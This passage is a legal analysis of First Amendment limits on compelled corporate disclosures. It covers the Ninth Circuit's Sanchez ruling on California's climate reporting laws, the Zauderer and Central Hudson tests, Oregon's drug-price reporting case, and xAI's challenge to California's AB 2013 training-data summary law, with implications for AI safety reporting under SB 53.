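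After the ruling, Holland & Knight (2026) said it was unclear whether NetChoice would seek another injunction. The state had agreed to a temporary stay of enforcement last time, so the firm thought the Code might remain unenforceable for a while.

### The replacement has no assessment duty

California replaced the Code with AB 2246 before the litigation ended. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the new law on 10 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Orrick. It does not require businesses to write impact assessments, prepare mitigation plans or send either to the state. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) links the removal of the assessments to the Ninth Circuit's ruling.

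The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 2246* (2026), instead requires businesses to take "reasonable steps" to prevent four kinds of harm to children: reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. This duty does not require a business to monitor or remove third-party content or to restrict lawful speech. The final text also doubles the maximum penalties.

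A business will still have to consider risks in order to take reasonable steps against them, but it won't have to give the Attorney General its opinion in writing. California has avoided the compelled-speech problem by regulating what companies do, though it has also given up the information the reports would have provided.

California still requires some assessments. On the same day, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires operators of companion chatbots to obtain an independent child-safety audit of their products by 1 January 2029 and at least every two years after that. The audit provision in Illinois' SB 315 also requires an outside auditor.

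## Why did emissions data survive and climate-risk reports fail in Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez?

The *NetChoice* panel objected to a risk assessment that made companies judge lawful speech, but it did not decide how the First Amendment applies to compelled assessments of other dangers. On 9 November 2026, a different Ninth Circuit panel ruled on such an assessment in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws. It let the state require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but found that the state probably cannot make them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions or publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change.

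### What SB 253 and SB 261 require

Governor Newsom signed both laws in October 2023. SB 253, the Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, covers US companies, including privately held ones, that do business in California and have annual revenue above $1 billion. Each year they must measure their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a private accounting standard, and report them to the California Air Resources Board.

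The protocol sorts emissions by source into three scopes. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) defines Scope 1 as emissions from sources that the company owns or directly controls. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions from sources that it does not own or directly control, anywhere in its chain of suppliers and customers. For a bread company, emissions from its gas ovens and diesel vans fall under Scope 1, and emissions from generating its factories' electricity fall under Scope 2. Scope 3 would include emissions from the farms that grow its wheat, from outside trucking firms and from the disposal of its wrappers.

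Companies had to file their first Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports by 10 November 2026, the day after the ruling. Scope 3 reporting was due to start in 2027.

SB 261, the Climate-Related Financial Risk Act, requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a report every two years on their climate-related financial risk and what they have done to reduce it or adapt to it. The risk may be physical, such as a flood that closes a factory, or it may come from the move away from fossil fuels, such as a carbon tax or a shift by customers to cleaner products. The report follows the framework of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, an international body that wrote its recommendations for voluntary use. Under that framework, a company describes who oversees climate risk, how the risk affects its strategy and financial planning, how it manages the risk, and which measurements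 and targets it uses.

The Ninth Circuit said SB 253 covers roughly 1,971 companies and SB 261 roughly 2,675, according to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

### How the case reached the Ninth Circuit

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and five other business groups sued in January 2024, claiming that both laws compelled speech, conflicted with the federal Clean Air Act and burdened interstate commerce. Judge Otis Wright, of the federal trial court in Los Angeles, denied a preliminary injunction in August 2025 because he considered the required reports commercial speech. The appeal concerned only the speech claim.

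On appeal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief* (2025) disputed that classification and argued that the laws would fail whichever test the court applied. Morrison Foerster (2025) reported that the Chamber also argued that investor "curiosity" does not justify compelling speech, that no evidence showed the laws would meaningfully cut emissions, and that the state had not proved widespread corporate deception.

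On 18 November 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 during the appeal but let SB 253 go ahead, without giving reasons. The first SB 261 reports were not due until 1 January 2026, so the state has never enforced that law. The business groups then withdrew their request for the Supreme Court to intervene.

### Why the Scope 1 and Scope 2 rules survived

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, first explained why an emissions total is commercial speech even when it appears in a report to a regulator and not in an advertisement or a contract. She reasoned that Scope 1 and 2 reports contain facts about the company's own operations and bear on "capital transactions", meaning decisions to invest in the company. Because high emissions may warn of lower returns, the majority wrote that the disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets" (quoted in WilmerHale, *Ninth Circuit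 Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026).

The comparison connects the ruling to *X Corp.*, where the panel accepted retail product warnings as commercial speech. The majority also had to distinguish emissions data from the content-moderation reports that failed in that case. It reasoned that a company can report its emissions without accepting blame for them, attaching moral significance to them or endorsing the state's climate policy. Climate change is politically contested, but a company can report how many tons of carbon dioxide its boilers emitted without taking a side.

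The majority then applied intermediate scrutiny. It did not decide whether the more lenient *Zauderer* review was available, because the Scope 1 and 2 rules passed the stricter test. The majority accepted two of California's three stated interests as substantial: reducing emissions and giving investors information that companies have and investors lack.

The state's other interest was preventing companies from misleading the public about their environmental record, but its evidence fell short. California pointed to companies that advertised their environmental commitments while lobbying against climate legislation. The majority found that doing both was not inherently misleading, and that California had not shown that companies discussing climate change routinely misled anyone. A state that defends a reporting law as a way to prevent deception therefore needs evidence that the deception is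 occurring.

California had quantitative evidence for its emissions requirement. The majority credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent where companies had to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions. The effect was modest, but intermediate scrutiny requires only that a law directly advance the state's interest, and the studies measured the effect of the same kind of reporting requirement that California had imposed.

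The business groups argued that California could have covered only publicly traded companies or estimated emissions itself. The majority rejected both alternatives, which it could do because its test does not require the least restrictive means. Under strict scrutiny, the 7 to 8 percent figure would probably not have been enough to uphold the rules, because a state that wants lower emissions can limit them directly. The majority relied on that alternative in its analysis of SB 261.

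### Judge Bennett's partial dissent

Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked all of SB 253. According to the National Law Review (2026), he reasoned that a company's emissions figures do not become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful. He had sat on the panels that decided *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*. His objection is similar to the *X Corp.* panel's example of managers' political affiliations, which some investors would also want to know.

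The majority can answer that it relied on more than investors' interest. The figures are factual, they describe the company's own activities, and they may indicate financial risk. These criteria would exclude the managers' politics, but they still stretch the older cases, in which the compelled statement concerned the terms or the subject of a particular deal, because an emissions total is not a term of any share sale. The financial link is also easy to see for an electricity company that burns coal but much harder to see for a privately owned software company with low emissions. The majority's wording, that emissions "may signal" lower returns, covers both.

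Judge Bennett agreed with the outcome on Scope 3 and SB 261, so all three judges voted to block those duties. Only Judge Nguyen and Judge Kiyo Matsumoto, a visiting trial judge from New York, supported the commercial-speech ruling that left the Scope 1 and 2 duties in place. A published majority opinion binds later panels regardless of the margin, but a 2–1 vote makes further review more likely.

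### Why the Scope 3 rule failed

The Scope 3 reporting requirement failed even though the reports also consist of numbers and don't require a company to express a view on climate policy. The majority held that emissions from independent suppliers and customers are too loosely connected to the reporting company's operations, and to investments in it, for the reports to be commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny.

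The majority assumed that California's interests were compelling and asked whether the rule was narrowly tailored. A company can produce a Scope 3 figure by collecting data from its suppliers, contractors and customers, or by estimating their emissions from industry averages and other substitutes. The majority thought neither method would be accurate enough to justify compelled disclosure when the state could instead encourage voluntary reporting or make its own estimates. It also considered the connection between these emissions and an informed investment decision too remote. California had offered no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions, and the majority did not accept studies of Scope 1 and 2 reporting as a substitute.

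By the majority's own reasoning, state estimates are a weak alternative. If companies cannot get accurate figures from their trading partners, a regulator with no commercial relationship to those partners is unlikely to do better. State estimates would protect companies from compelled speech, as strict scrutiny is meant to do, but would not give investors better information.

There is also a substantial case that investors need the figures. Accounting firms estimate that Scope 3 makes up 70 to 90 percent of an average company's footprint, according to California Political Review's *California is at the center of the corporate emissions fight* (2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 253 as a state senator and later wrote SB 53, complained after the ruling that a company could contract its emissions out to other firms and escape responsibility for them. A bread company that closes its own bakeries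 and buys loaves from a contractor would move most of its Scope 1 emissions into Scope 3. A report without Scope 3 would then show lower emissions even though the total had not changed.

Columbia Law School's *Scope 3 Emissions in Corporate Reporting* (2025) reports that investors overwhelmingly support mandatory Scope 3 disclosure and that 48 percent of large-cap companies already disclose these emissions. The figure helps the state because it undercuts the claim that investors do not use the information and suggests that large companies can produce it. It also helps the challengers because it shows that voluntary disclosure is already widespread. The court could find the rule likely invalid without resolving that dispute because strict scrutiny put the burden of proof on the state.

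### Why the climate-risk reports failed

The majority held that SB 261 reports were noncommercial speech because they required "subjective ideological assessments" (quoted by WilmerHale). Yet the reports concern the company's own finances, a subject close to the one that made Scope 1 and 2 reports commercial speech. Investors care whether a flood or a carbon tax would hurt a company's earnings.

According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the opinion, the majority found that the reports required both predictions and normative judgments. A company would have to estimate the effects of future legislation, litigation and damage to its reputation, and say how climate change should influence its business model and planning. The majority concluded that such statements go beyond economic information about a transaction, and that the law made companies express value-laden judgments on a politically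 contested subject within a framework the state had chosen.

California had tried to avoid this conclusion at oral argument in January 2026. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, the state described SB 261 as ordinary business-risk disclosure and argued that a company can disclose a risk without endorsing any policy. It gave the example of the war in Ukraine, which a company can report as a business risk without taking a position on the war (Akin Gump, 2026). A supporting brief from the U.C. Berkeley Center for Consumer Law & Economic Justice also denied that the law made companies give opinions on climate change. The Chamber replied that California had adopted voluntary frameworks in full, without narrowing them to address a specific harm such as deception, and that the reports had nothing to do with sales or marketing.

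California's argument is strong for disclosures about physical risks. A company that says a rising river threatens its warehouse is making a prediction with little ideological content. The same is true of a company that says a proposed carbon tax would add $40 million to its costs, without saying whether the tax is a good idea. The argument is weaker for disclosures about strategy. A company that tells the public how it is changing its business in response to climate change, or that it plans no changes, reveals how seriously it takes the problem. The *X Corp.* panel had made a similar point about platforms with no misinformation policy.

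The majority could have treated the forecasts of physical damage separately from the statements about strategy, but it found all of SB 261 likely unconstitutional. That result is harsh for the state because the required framework includes ordinary business information as well as the contested judgments.

SB 261 failed strict scrutiny. The majority said that California could inform investors through less restrictive means, such as incentives for voluntary disclosure, and could reduce emissions by regulating them. The state had not shown that climate-risk reports would reduce emissions. But voluntary incentives might not persuade the companies that investors most need to hear from to disclose their risks, because a company with alarming prospects has the strongest reason to decline.

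This part of the ruling weakens the narrow reading of *NetChoice*, on which the defect was that companies had to judge lawful speech and keep it from children. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to SB 261 even though the law did not make companies judge or restrict anyone's speech. A compelled risk report can therefore fail without any element of censorship. The majority relied heavily on the political and ideological character of the judgments SB 261 required, so the ruling does not go as far as the broad reading, which would treat every compelled opinion about risk as suspect.

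### The factors that separated the duties

| | Scope 1 and 2 (SB 253) | Scope 3 (SB 253) | Climate-risk reports (SB 261) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct | The company's operations and energy use | Suppliers, customers and other third parties | The company's own business, facing outside events |
| Measurement or forecast | Measurement of past emissions | Measurement of past emissions, partly from industry averages | Forecast, with judgments about strategy |
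| Link to a transaction | Close enough: may signal investment risk | Too remote | Beyond economic information tied to a transaction |
| Political contest | No position required | Not the reason for failure | Value-laden judgments required |
| Test applied | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
| Likely outcome | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |

Which test applies depends on whether the disclosure is linked to a transaction, and the majority used the other factors mainly to judge whether that link existed. A state cannot rely on one favorable factor alone. The Scope 3 reports were factual but failed because they concerned third parties, and the SB 261 reports failed because of the judgments they required, even though they concerned the company itself.

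The line between a company's own operations and other people's conduct is less sharp than the outcome suggests. Scope 2 emissions come from power stations that someone else usually owns. The majority grouped them with Scope 1, which makes sense if what matters is that the company chose to buy the energy and can read the amount off its bills. But a company also chooses its packaging and its employees' flights, and has invoices for both, and those emissions fall under Scope 3. The majority treated Scope 3 as a single category, so it is unclear whether a required report limited to emissions from a company's direct purchases would count as commercial speech.

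The difference between measuring and estimating is also a matter of degree. Companies commonly calculate even Scope 1 emissions by multiplying the fuel they burned by a standard factor, and nobody in the case treated that as opinion. An estimate seems to become a problem when it depends on data the company does not have.

The majority did not decide whether a forecast alone would make a report noncommercial, because SB 261 required forecasts on a politically divisive subject. A company's forecast of a technical hazard in its own product, such as an AI developer's estimate of what its model could do, is uncertain like an SB 261 report but may not be ideological.

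### What the trial court must decide, and further review

The panel sent one question about SB 253 back to Judge Wright, which is whether the Scope 3 rule is severable from the rest of the law. If it is not, he would probably have to block the whole law, including the Scope 1 and 2 duties that the majority upheld. The National Law Review notes that SB 253 contains a clause preserving the rest of the law if a court invalidates part of it. Such clauses carry weight in California, but courts also ask whether the remaining provisions can work alone and whether the legislature would have passed them without the invalid part. The remaining provisions seem able to work alone, since Scope 1 and 2 reporting started a year before Scope 3 reporting was due to begin. But the business groups could argue that lawmakers wanted a complete account of each company's footprint and would not have passed a law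 that covered only a small share of it.

The case continues on the merits because the ruling decided only which claims were likely to succeed. California could still introduce the evidence it lacked, such as studies of how Scope 3 reporting affects emissions or investment decisions. Better evidence would help California less in defending SB 261, because that law's main defect was the kind of statement it required.

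Either side had until 23 November 2026 to ask the panel or a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the appeal, unless the court granted an extension. No news report of a rehearing petition or a request for Supreme Court review had appeared by late November, though a party may have filed one without coverage. The deadline to seek Supreme Court review is ordinarily 90 days after judgment, which falls in early February 2027, but a timely rehearing petition would postpone it.

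## Does the relaxed Zauderer test apply outside advertising?

The *Sanchez* majority upheld part of California's emissions law without deciding whether the more lenient *Zauderer* review applied. A state defending an AI safety law would much prefer that review, because it could then win with little evidence. But a safety framework on a developer's website is not part of an advertisement, and the Ninth Circuit has only partly answered whether *Zauderer* applies to disclosures outside advertising.

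### The lawyer's advertisement

In 1982 Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Columbus, Ohio, placed an advertisement in 36 newspapers seeking women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisement included a promise about legal fees, a drawing of the device and some legal advice. Ohio's disciplinary authorities objected to the drawing, the advice and the failure to mention court costs.

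The Supreme Court applied *Central Hudson* to Ohio's bans on the drawing and the advice, and held that the state could not punish Zauderer for either because neither was misleading. For his failure to mention costs, it applied a test that is easier for the state to pass. Justice Byron White reasoned that Ohio had only required Zauderer to add information, not stopped him from telling the public anything. The First Amendment protects commercial speech mainly because it informs customers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding a particular fact. Ohio also did not have to prove with surveys that readers were misled, since the Court thought it obvious that many people do not know the difference between fees and costs.

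The Court upheld another disclosure rule on the same reasoning in *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010). A 2005 federal law required firms that advertised help with debt to say that they were debt relief agencies and helped people file for bankruptcy. A Minnesota law firm argued that *Central Hudson* should apply. The Court disagreed because the rule, much like Ohio's, targeted advertisements that misled people by promising to erase debts without mentioning bankruptcy, required only an accurate statement about the firm's legal status and services, and left the firm free to say more.

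Neither case required the Court to decide whether the test covers disclosures that do not correct deception, or disclosures that do not accompany an advertisement. Judges often discuss these two questions together, but a court can answer yes to one and no to the other. For example, a health warning on a poster is part of an advertisement but does not correct deception.

### Meat labels and the general test

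On the broadest reading, *Zauderer* is the general test for compelled commercial disclosures of fact, while *Central Hudson* governs restrictions on commercial speech. The leading decision is *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), from the full D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It concerned a Department of Agriculture rule that required labels on many cuts of meat to show where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Meat companies argued that *Zauderer* did not apply because the rule did not correct any deception.

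Judge Stephen Williams, writing for the majority, answered that Justice White's reasoning did not depend on deception. He reasoned that a seller has little interest in hiding a plain fact about a product, whatever the government's reason for requiring its disclosure. The majority accepted reasons for the rule other than preventing deception, including the long history of country-of-origin labels, consumers' demand for them, and their possible use in an outbreak of food-borne disease. It also explained that the government needed little evidence because requiring a fact on the package obviously serves the aim of giving buyers that fact.

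The decision extended *Zauderer* to more government purposes, but it concerned a label on meat for sale. A year later, a panel of the same court refused to apply the test to a public report on minerals from a war zone, partly because the report was neither an advertisement nor a label.

In 2022, two other appeals courts took the test further from advertising. The Fifth Circuit used it to uphold Texas's disclosure rules for social media platforms, and the Eleventh Circuit used it to uphold most of Florida's. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned that users are customers who supply their data in exchange for access to the platform, and that the platform's standards are part of the terms of that exchange. It rejected Florida's requirement that platforms give users a thorough explanation each time they removed a post. The court found this unduly burdensome because the volume of removals and damages of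 up to $100,000 per claim would discourage platforms from moderating at all.

In 2024 the Supreme Court set aside both judgments because the lower courts had analyzed the facial challenges incorrectly. It told them to ask whether the required explanations "unduly burden expression," and it cited *Zauderer*. The citation helps states argue that the test applies outside advertising, because the explanations were not part of any advertisement. But the Court was giving instructions for further proceedings and did not discuss how far the test extends.

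Ninth Circuit precedent supports the broad reading of which government purposes *Zauderer* covers. In a 2019 case about a San Francisco ordinance that required health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks, the en banc court held that *Zauderer* applies to health and safety warnings as well as to corrections of deception. The city still lost because its warning had to fill a fifth of each advertisement and its own evidence suggested that a smaller one would work.

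The court has also applied the test outside advertising. It upheld a Berkeley ordinance that required shops to inform phone buyers about radiation guidelines. In 2003 it relied on *Zauderer*'s reasoning to uphold a federal rule that required storm sewer operators to teach the public about the dangers of dumping waste. The sewer rule is closer to an AI safety reporting requirement because it protected the general public and did not depend on a sale.

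### An exception within Central Hudson

Other judges apply *Central Hudson* to commercial speech by default and treat *Zauderer* as an exception that the state must show it qualifies for. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit and now a Supreme Court justice, took a version of this view in the meat case. He agreed that the labels were lawful but wrote that the government still had to show a substantial interest, as *Central Hudson* requires. He read *Zauderer* as governing only how closely a disclosure must fit that interest.

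Under this approach, which the *X Corp.* panel shared, a disclosure that does not qualify for the exception may still survive *Central Hudson*. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that some courts start with *Central Hudson*, the stricter test, and never reach *Zauderer* if the law passes. The state then wins, but the next state to defend a disclosure law gets no guidance about *Zauderer*.

The choice between these two readings rarely affects the result for a plainly factual product label. It matters more for an unfamiliar kind of disclosure, because a judge who regards *Zauderer* as an exception will probably not apply it when in doubt.

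### A rule only for correcting deception

The narrowest reading confines the test to disclosures that keep commercial speech from misleading people. Judges Janice Rogers Brown and Karen Henderson defended this reading in dissent in the meat-labeling case. Judge Brown argued that *Zauderer* depended on the state's power over deceptive advertising, and that the labeling rule's real purpose was to help American ranchers against foreign competitors. On this reading, a state may require a correction to a misleading advertisement because it could ban the advertisement, but it has no comparable power over a company that has said nothing misleading.

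This reading has some support in a 2001 Supreme Court decision that struck down a federal program requiring mushroom growers to pay for generic mushroom advertising. The Court distinguished *Zauderer* as a case about a disclosure needed to keep voluntary advertisements from misleading consumers. Justice Clarence Thomas goes further. In *Milavetz*, he doubted that compelled disclosures burden speech less than bans do, and in 2024 he called on the Court to reconsider *Zauderer*.

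Sokhansanj and Arnold call the narrow reading a minority position. Still, the trial judge in xAI's challenge to California's training-data law gave weight to the test's limited history when he chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer*. The narrow reading explains the two Supreme Court cases well, but it is harder to reconcile with the many ordinary disclosures, from calorie counts to health warnings, that courts have upheld without asking whether a seller deceived anyone. In 2018 the Supreme Court said it did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings or purely factual disclosures about commercial products. Those disclosures could also survive under *Central Hudson*, so the statement does not refute the narrow reading.

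Business groups also make a more direct objection, that free-standing reports are not commercial speech at all. In the climate case, Judge Wright had reasoned that the required reports "function as advertisements" because many companies already used the same kind of information to promote their brands. He cited evidence that 82 percent of the North American companies in one set of large firms had publicly pledged to cut emissions. The Washington Legal Foundation, a public-interest law firm that promotes free enterprise, argued in its appeal brief that he had confused what some companies choose to say with what the law made all of them say. It said a two-sentence statement about sustainability on a corporate website is nothing like a detailed report on how a board weighs climate risk.

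The same dispute could arise over AI. Developers publish system cards partly to reassure customers, and California could argue that its required reports resemble that promotional material. The foundation would have a strong reply for the parts of a safety framework that developers have never used in marketing, such as plans for an emergency inside the company. The *Sanchez* majority upheld the emissions rules without adopting Judge Wright's theory.

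### What Oregon's drug makers had to report

The Ninth Circuit discussed free-standing business reports most fully in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a challenge to a 2018 Oregon law on drug prices. The law covers prescription drugs that cost at least $100 for a month's supply or a shorter course of treatment and whose price rose by 10 percent or more in the previous calendar year. Manufacturers must report on each such drug to the state's Department of Consumer and Business Services, which posts the information on its website. The department may not post a trade secret unless the public interest requires it, and it has never posted one, although manufacturers had claimed 4,865 trade secrets by May 2020.

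PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, sued in December 2019, focusing on one item, the "factors that contributed to the price increase." The department's regulation had expanded this into a narrative explanation of all major financial and nonfinancial reasons for the increase. On 26 August 2025, two of the three appeals judges upheld the whole list, while Judge Carlos Bea would have blocked about half of it.

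| What the manufacturer must report | Judge Bea's view |
|---|---|
| Price and percentage increase; time on the market; sales revenue; launch price and five years of increases; ten highest prices abroad | Factual commercial information, probably valid |
| Reasons for the increase; generic versions; publicly funded research costs; manufacturing, marketing, distribution and safety-research costs; profit; anything else relevant; supporting documents | Pricing strategy, subject to strict scrutiny |

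The trial judge, Michael Mosman, had considered the reports commercial speech but refused to apply *Zauderer* because the law made companies justify themselves on a controversial subject. He found that the law failed *Central Hudson* because Oregon had no data showing that the reports would lower drug prices. He struck down everything on the law's list of required disclosures, though PhRMA had argued only about the requirement to explain price increases.

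### Why the reports counted as commercial speech

Judge Lucy Koh, writing for the majority, acknowledged that the usual tests fit such reports badly. A filing with a state agency does not propose a sale, it is not an advertisement, and the company writes it because the law requires it. She borrowed an example from a dissent in the D.C. Circuit's minerals case. If Oregon had made manufacturers announce price increases in every television commercial, the announcements would clearly be commercial speech and would get lenient review. She reasoned that it would be strange to review the same facts more strictly because they appeared in one yearly report, which is a lighter burden.

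The majority therefore looked at the connection between the information and a sale. The reports contained economic facts about particular products on the market, and the legislature required them to help buyers negotiate better prices. Outside the sale of a drug, the majority said, the information had no independent expressive meaning. It distinguished *X Corp.* on the ground that people argue about the meaning of hate speech even when they are not discussing a platform's terms. The state's lawyer had told the judges that a manufacturer could satisfy the disputed item with a short list, such as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return."

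Judge Bea replied that a list would suffice only if it explained the increase. For example, a company that raised a price because it expected tariffs to hurt its competitors would have to reveal that forecast. He compared the manufacturer to a Ford dealer, whom buyers do not expect to explain how Ford's managers estimated competitors' prices. He also thought the majority had misread California's law, which required a platform to report only how it defined hate speech for its own purposes, not to say what hate speech is.

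His comparison with *X Corp.* is difficult to answer. The panel there gave full protection to a company's "opinions about and reasons for" its policies, and Oregon's regulation required a narrative of reasons. The majority could uphold the regulation only by reading *X Corp.* as a case about political and ideological statements. The *Sanchez* majority strengthened that reading when it also relied on the ideological character of California's climate-risk reports. For AI developers, this reading implies that protection for a company's reasons depends in part on their subject.

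Judge Bea did not adopt the narrow reading of *Zauderer*. He cited the case to support requiring manufacturers to report plain price and sales data, even though they would report it to an agency and not in an advertisement.

### Why Oregon won under Central Hudson

The majority did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied, because it concluded that the law passed intermediate scrutiny anyway. It accepted that a state cannot require a disclosure merely to satisfy consumers' curiosity. But it found that Oregon had a substantial interest in correcting an imbalance of information in a market where the state is a major buyer. Oregon spent more than $1.3 billion on drugs for two public health programs in 2022.

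Judge Mosman had asked for proof that the law lowered prices, but Oregon had never claimed that it would. Its goal was to give buyers information and bargaining power, and the majority thought it common sense that publishing prices and costs would provide both. A state thus has less to prove if its stated goal is to inform people than if it promises a result. The *Sanchez* majority credited measured reductions in emissions, but California had claimed those reductions as a goal.

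PhRMA's only tailoring argument was that the law left out other companies in the supply chain, which matters little under intermediate scrutiny. The majority also noted that Oregon published the information itself, so companies were free to say what they liked to their customers.

The majority discussed at length a different approach that it preferred but did not adopt. Under that approach, a law requiring reports to a government agency would face strict scrutiny only if it forced the company to make a political or ideological statement, and courts would not have to decide whether the reports were commercial speech. Judge Bea objected that states would then turn public disclosures into agency filings to escape review. The majority said it did not have to decide whether *X Corp.* ruled the approach out, so a later panel remains free to reject it.

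### The petition at the Supreme Court

The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in October 2025, and on 20 February 2026 PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to hear it. The case is now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*, after the department's current director. Oregon at first chose not to respond, but the justices requested a response on 30 March, a few days after xAI filed a brief (Supreme Court docket, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, 2026).

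On 22 June 2026 the Court asked the federal government whether it should hear the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). Morgan (2026), who works for the Washington Legal Foundation and supports PhRMA, writes in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech Law* that the Court does this in about a dozen cases a year. The request shows interest but does not commit the justices to anything. Georgetown Law's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* tracker lists the petition as pending.

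According to Morgan, xAI warns that if Oregon wins, a state could demand any information it thinks might interest consumers. That overstates the ruling, since the majority said curiosity was not a sufficient reason and relied on the close link to drug sales. The warning is a stronger objection to the phrase "information asymmetries," because companies almost always know more about their products than buyers do.

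Even if the Court takes the case, it may not settle how far *Zauderer* reaches. The petition's free-speech question, as given in SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026), is whether a reporting law is subject to intermediate scrutiny, and satisfies it, whenever the law aims to correct information asymmetries about a product. *Zauderer* would be irrelevant to free-standing reports if the Court ruled that they are not commercial speech, while a ruling for Oregon could leave the lenient test as uncertain as it is now.

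### A safety report on a developer's website

Under *X Corp.*, California would have to show that its safety reports are commercial speech, not just that they are factual, before it could rely on *Zauderer*. The state can cite the 2019 ruling on sugary drinks to show that protecting public safety is an acceptable purpose, and the phone and sewer cases to show that a disclosure need not appear in an advertisement. *Stolfi* and *Sanchez* confirm that a report can be commercial speech without being an advertisement. But both majorities tied the information to a buyer's or investor's decision, whereas an AI safety framework is mainly for people who might be harmed by a model they never bought.

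The basic facts that every developer must publish with a model, such as its intended uses and supported languages, are much easier to connect to a customer's decision. They resemble the meat labels and could qualify for *Zauderer* review under any reading except the narrow one.

The *Stolfi* majority's preferred approach would not help California defend a requirement to publish frameworks, because it concerned reports to an agency. SB 53 makes developers post the frameworks themselves, the kind of requirement the majority called a direct disclosure and distinguished from Oregon's system. A challenger could add that it would be less burdensome for California to collect the frameworks and publish them on a state website.

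New York precedents are more favorable to disclosure laws. The Second Circuit applied *Zauderer* to New York City's calorie rule without requiring any deception, and Judge Cronan applied it to reports that platforms file with the state, which accompany no advertisement. A federal judge in Manhattan could also apply it to the RAISE Act if she regarded a developer's report as information about a product.

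California would be safer preparing to defend its law under *Central Hudson*. It should define its goal as giving the public and officials information that only developers have, because *Stolfi* allows a state to support that goal with common sense. If California claims that the reports will prevent catastrophes, a court may ask for evidence, and no state has yet had such a law in force long enough to collect any.

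## What is at stake in xAI's challenge to training-data summaries?

California is already defending one AI disclosure law under these tests. Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), enacted in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and is now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the requirement took effect. *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance* (Swift, 2026) describes the case as the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court.

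The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November. Training-data summaries are easier to defend than safety reports because they consist mostly of facts about a product. If California cannot require these summaries under AB 2013, it will struggle to defend the safety reports required by SB 53. However, a ruling upholding AB 2013 would not show that SB 53 is valid.

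### What the summary must contain

AB 2013 calls for a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind a system and lists twelve topics that it must cover.

| Subject | Topics |
|---|---|
| Origin | Sources or owners of the datasets; whether the developer bought or licensed them; whether they include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material |
| Contents | Number of data points; types of data points; whether there is personal information; whether there is aggregate consumer information |
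| Dates | When the data was collected; when the developer first used it |
| Processing | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why; whether it used synthetic (artificially generated) data |
| Purpose | How the datasets further the system's intended purpose |

The requirement covers generative AI that Californians can use, free or paid, if it was released or substantially modified since 1 January 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the law has no size threshold, so a small company has the same duty as OpenAI. The law exempts a few uses, such as flying aircraft and national defense. It sets no penalty of its own, and the state would probably enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition.

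A training-data summary describes what went into a model, while a safety report estimates what the model might do and explains what the company will do about it. Ten of the twelve topics that AB 2013 requires in a summary involve only facts about the past or present. The other two involve purposes, but none requires the developer to say whether its product is dangerous. AB 2013 is harsher than SB 53 in one respect, because it has no provision for redacting trade secrets. SB 53 lets developers redact them from what they publish, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

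The statute does not specify how detailed a high-level summary must be, and developers have kept theirs general. OpenAI has one summary for its systems that lists broad sources, including public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. xAI has also posted a summary, in the same document as its safety framework.

### Why Judge Bernal refused to block the law

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction in January 2026. It called AB 2013 "a content- and viewpoint-based requirement that triggers and fails strict scrutiny", as quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court for central California, denied the motion on 4 March.

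Judge Bernal first held that the summaries were probably commercial speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces his reasoning at length. Ninth Circuit cases had allowed compelled disclosures that informed people about an actual or possible sale without proposing one. He thought AB 2013 required this kind of disclosure, because customers can use the summaries to choose between models and decide how far to rely on them. A doctor, for example, may want to know whether a developer trained its model on medical data.

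xAI had argued that the law was really an attempt to change what its models say. It quoted a complaint about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Judge Bernal replied that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, a union group that supported the bill, and appeared nowhere in the statute. He accepted that some people would use the summaries to look for political bias but saw that as one of many things a customer may consider.

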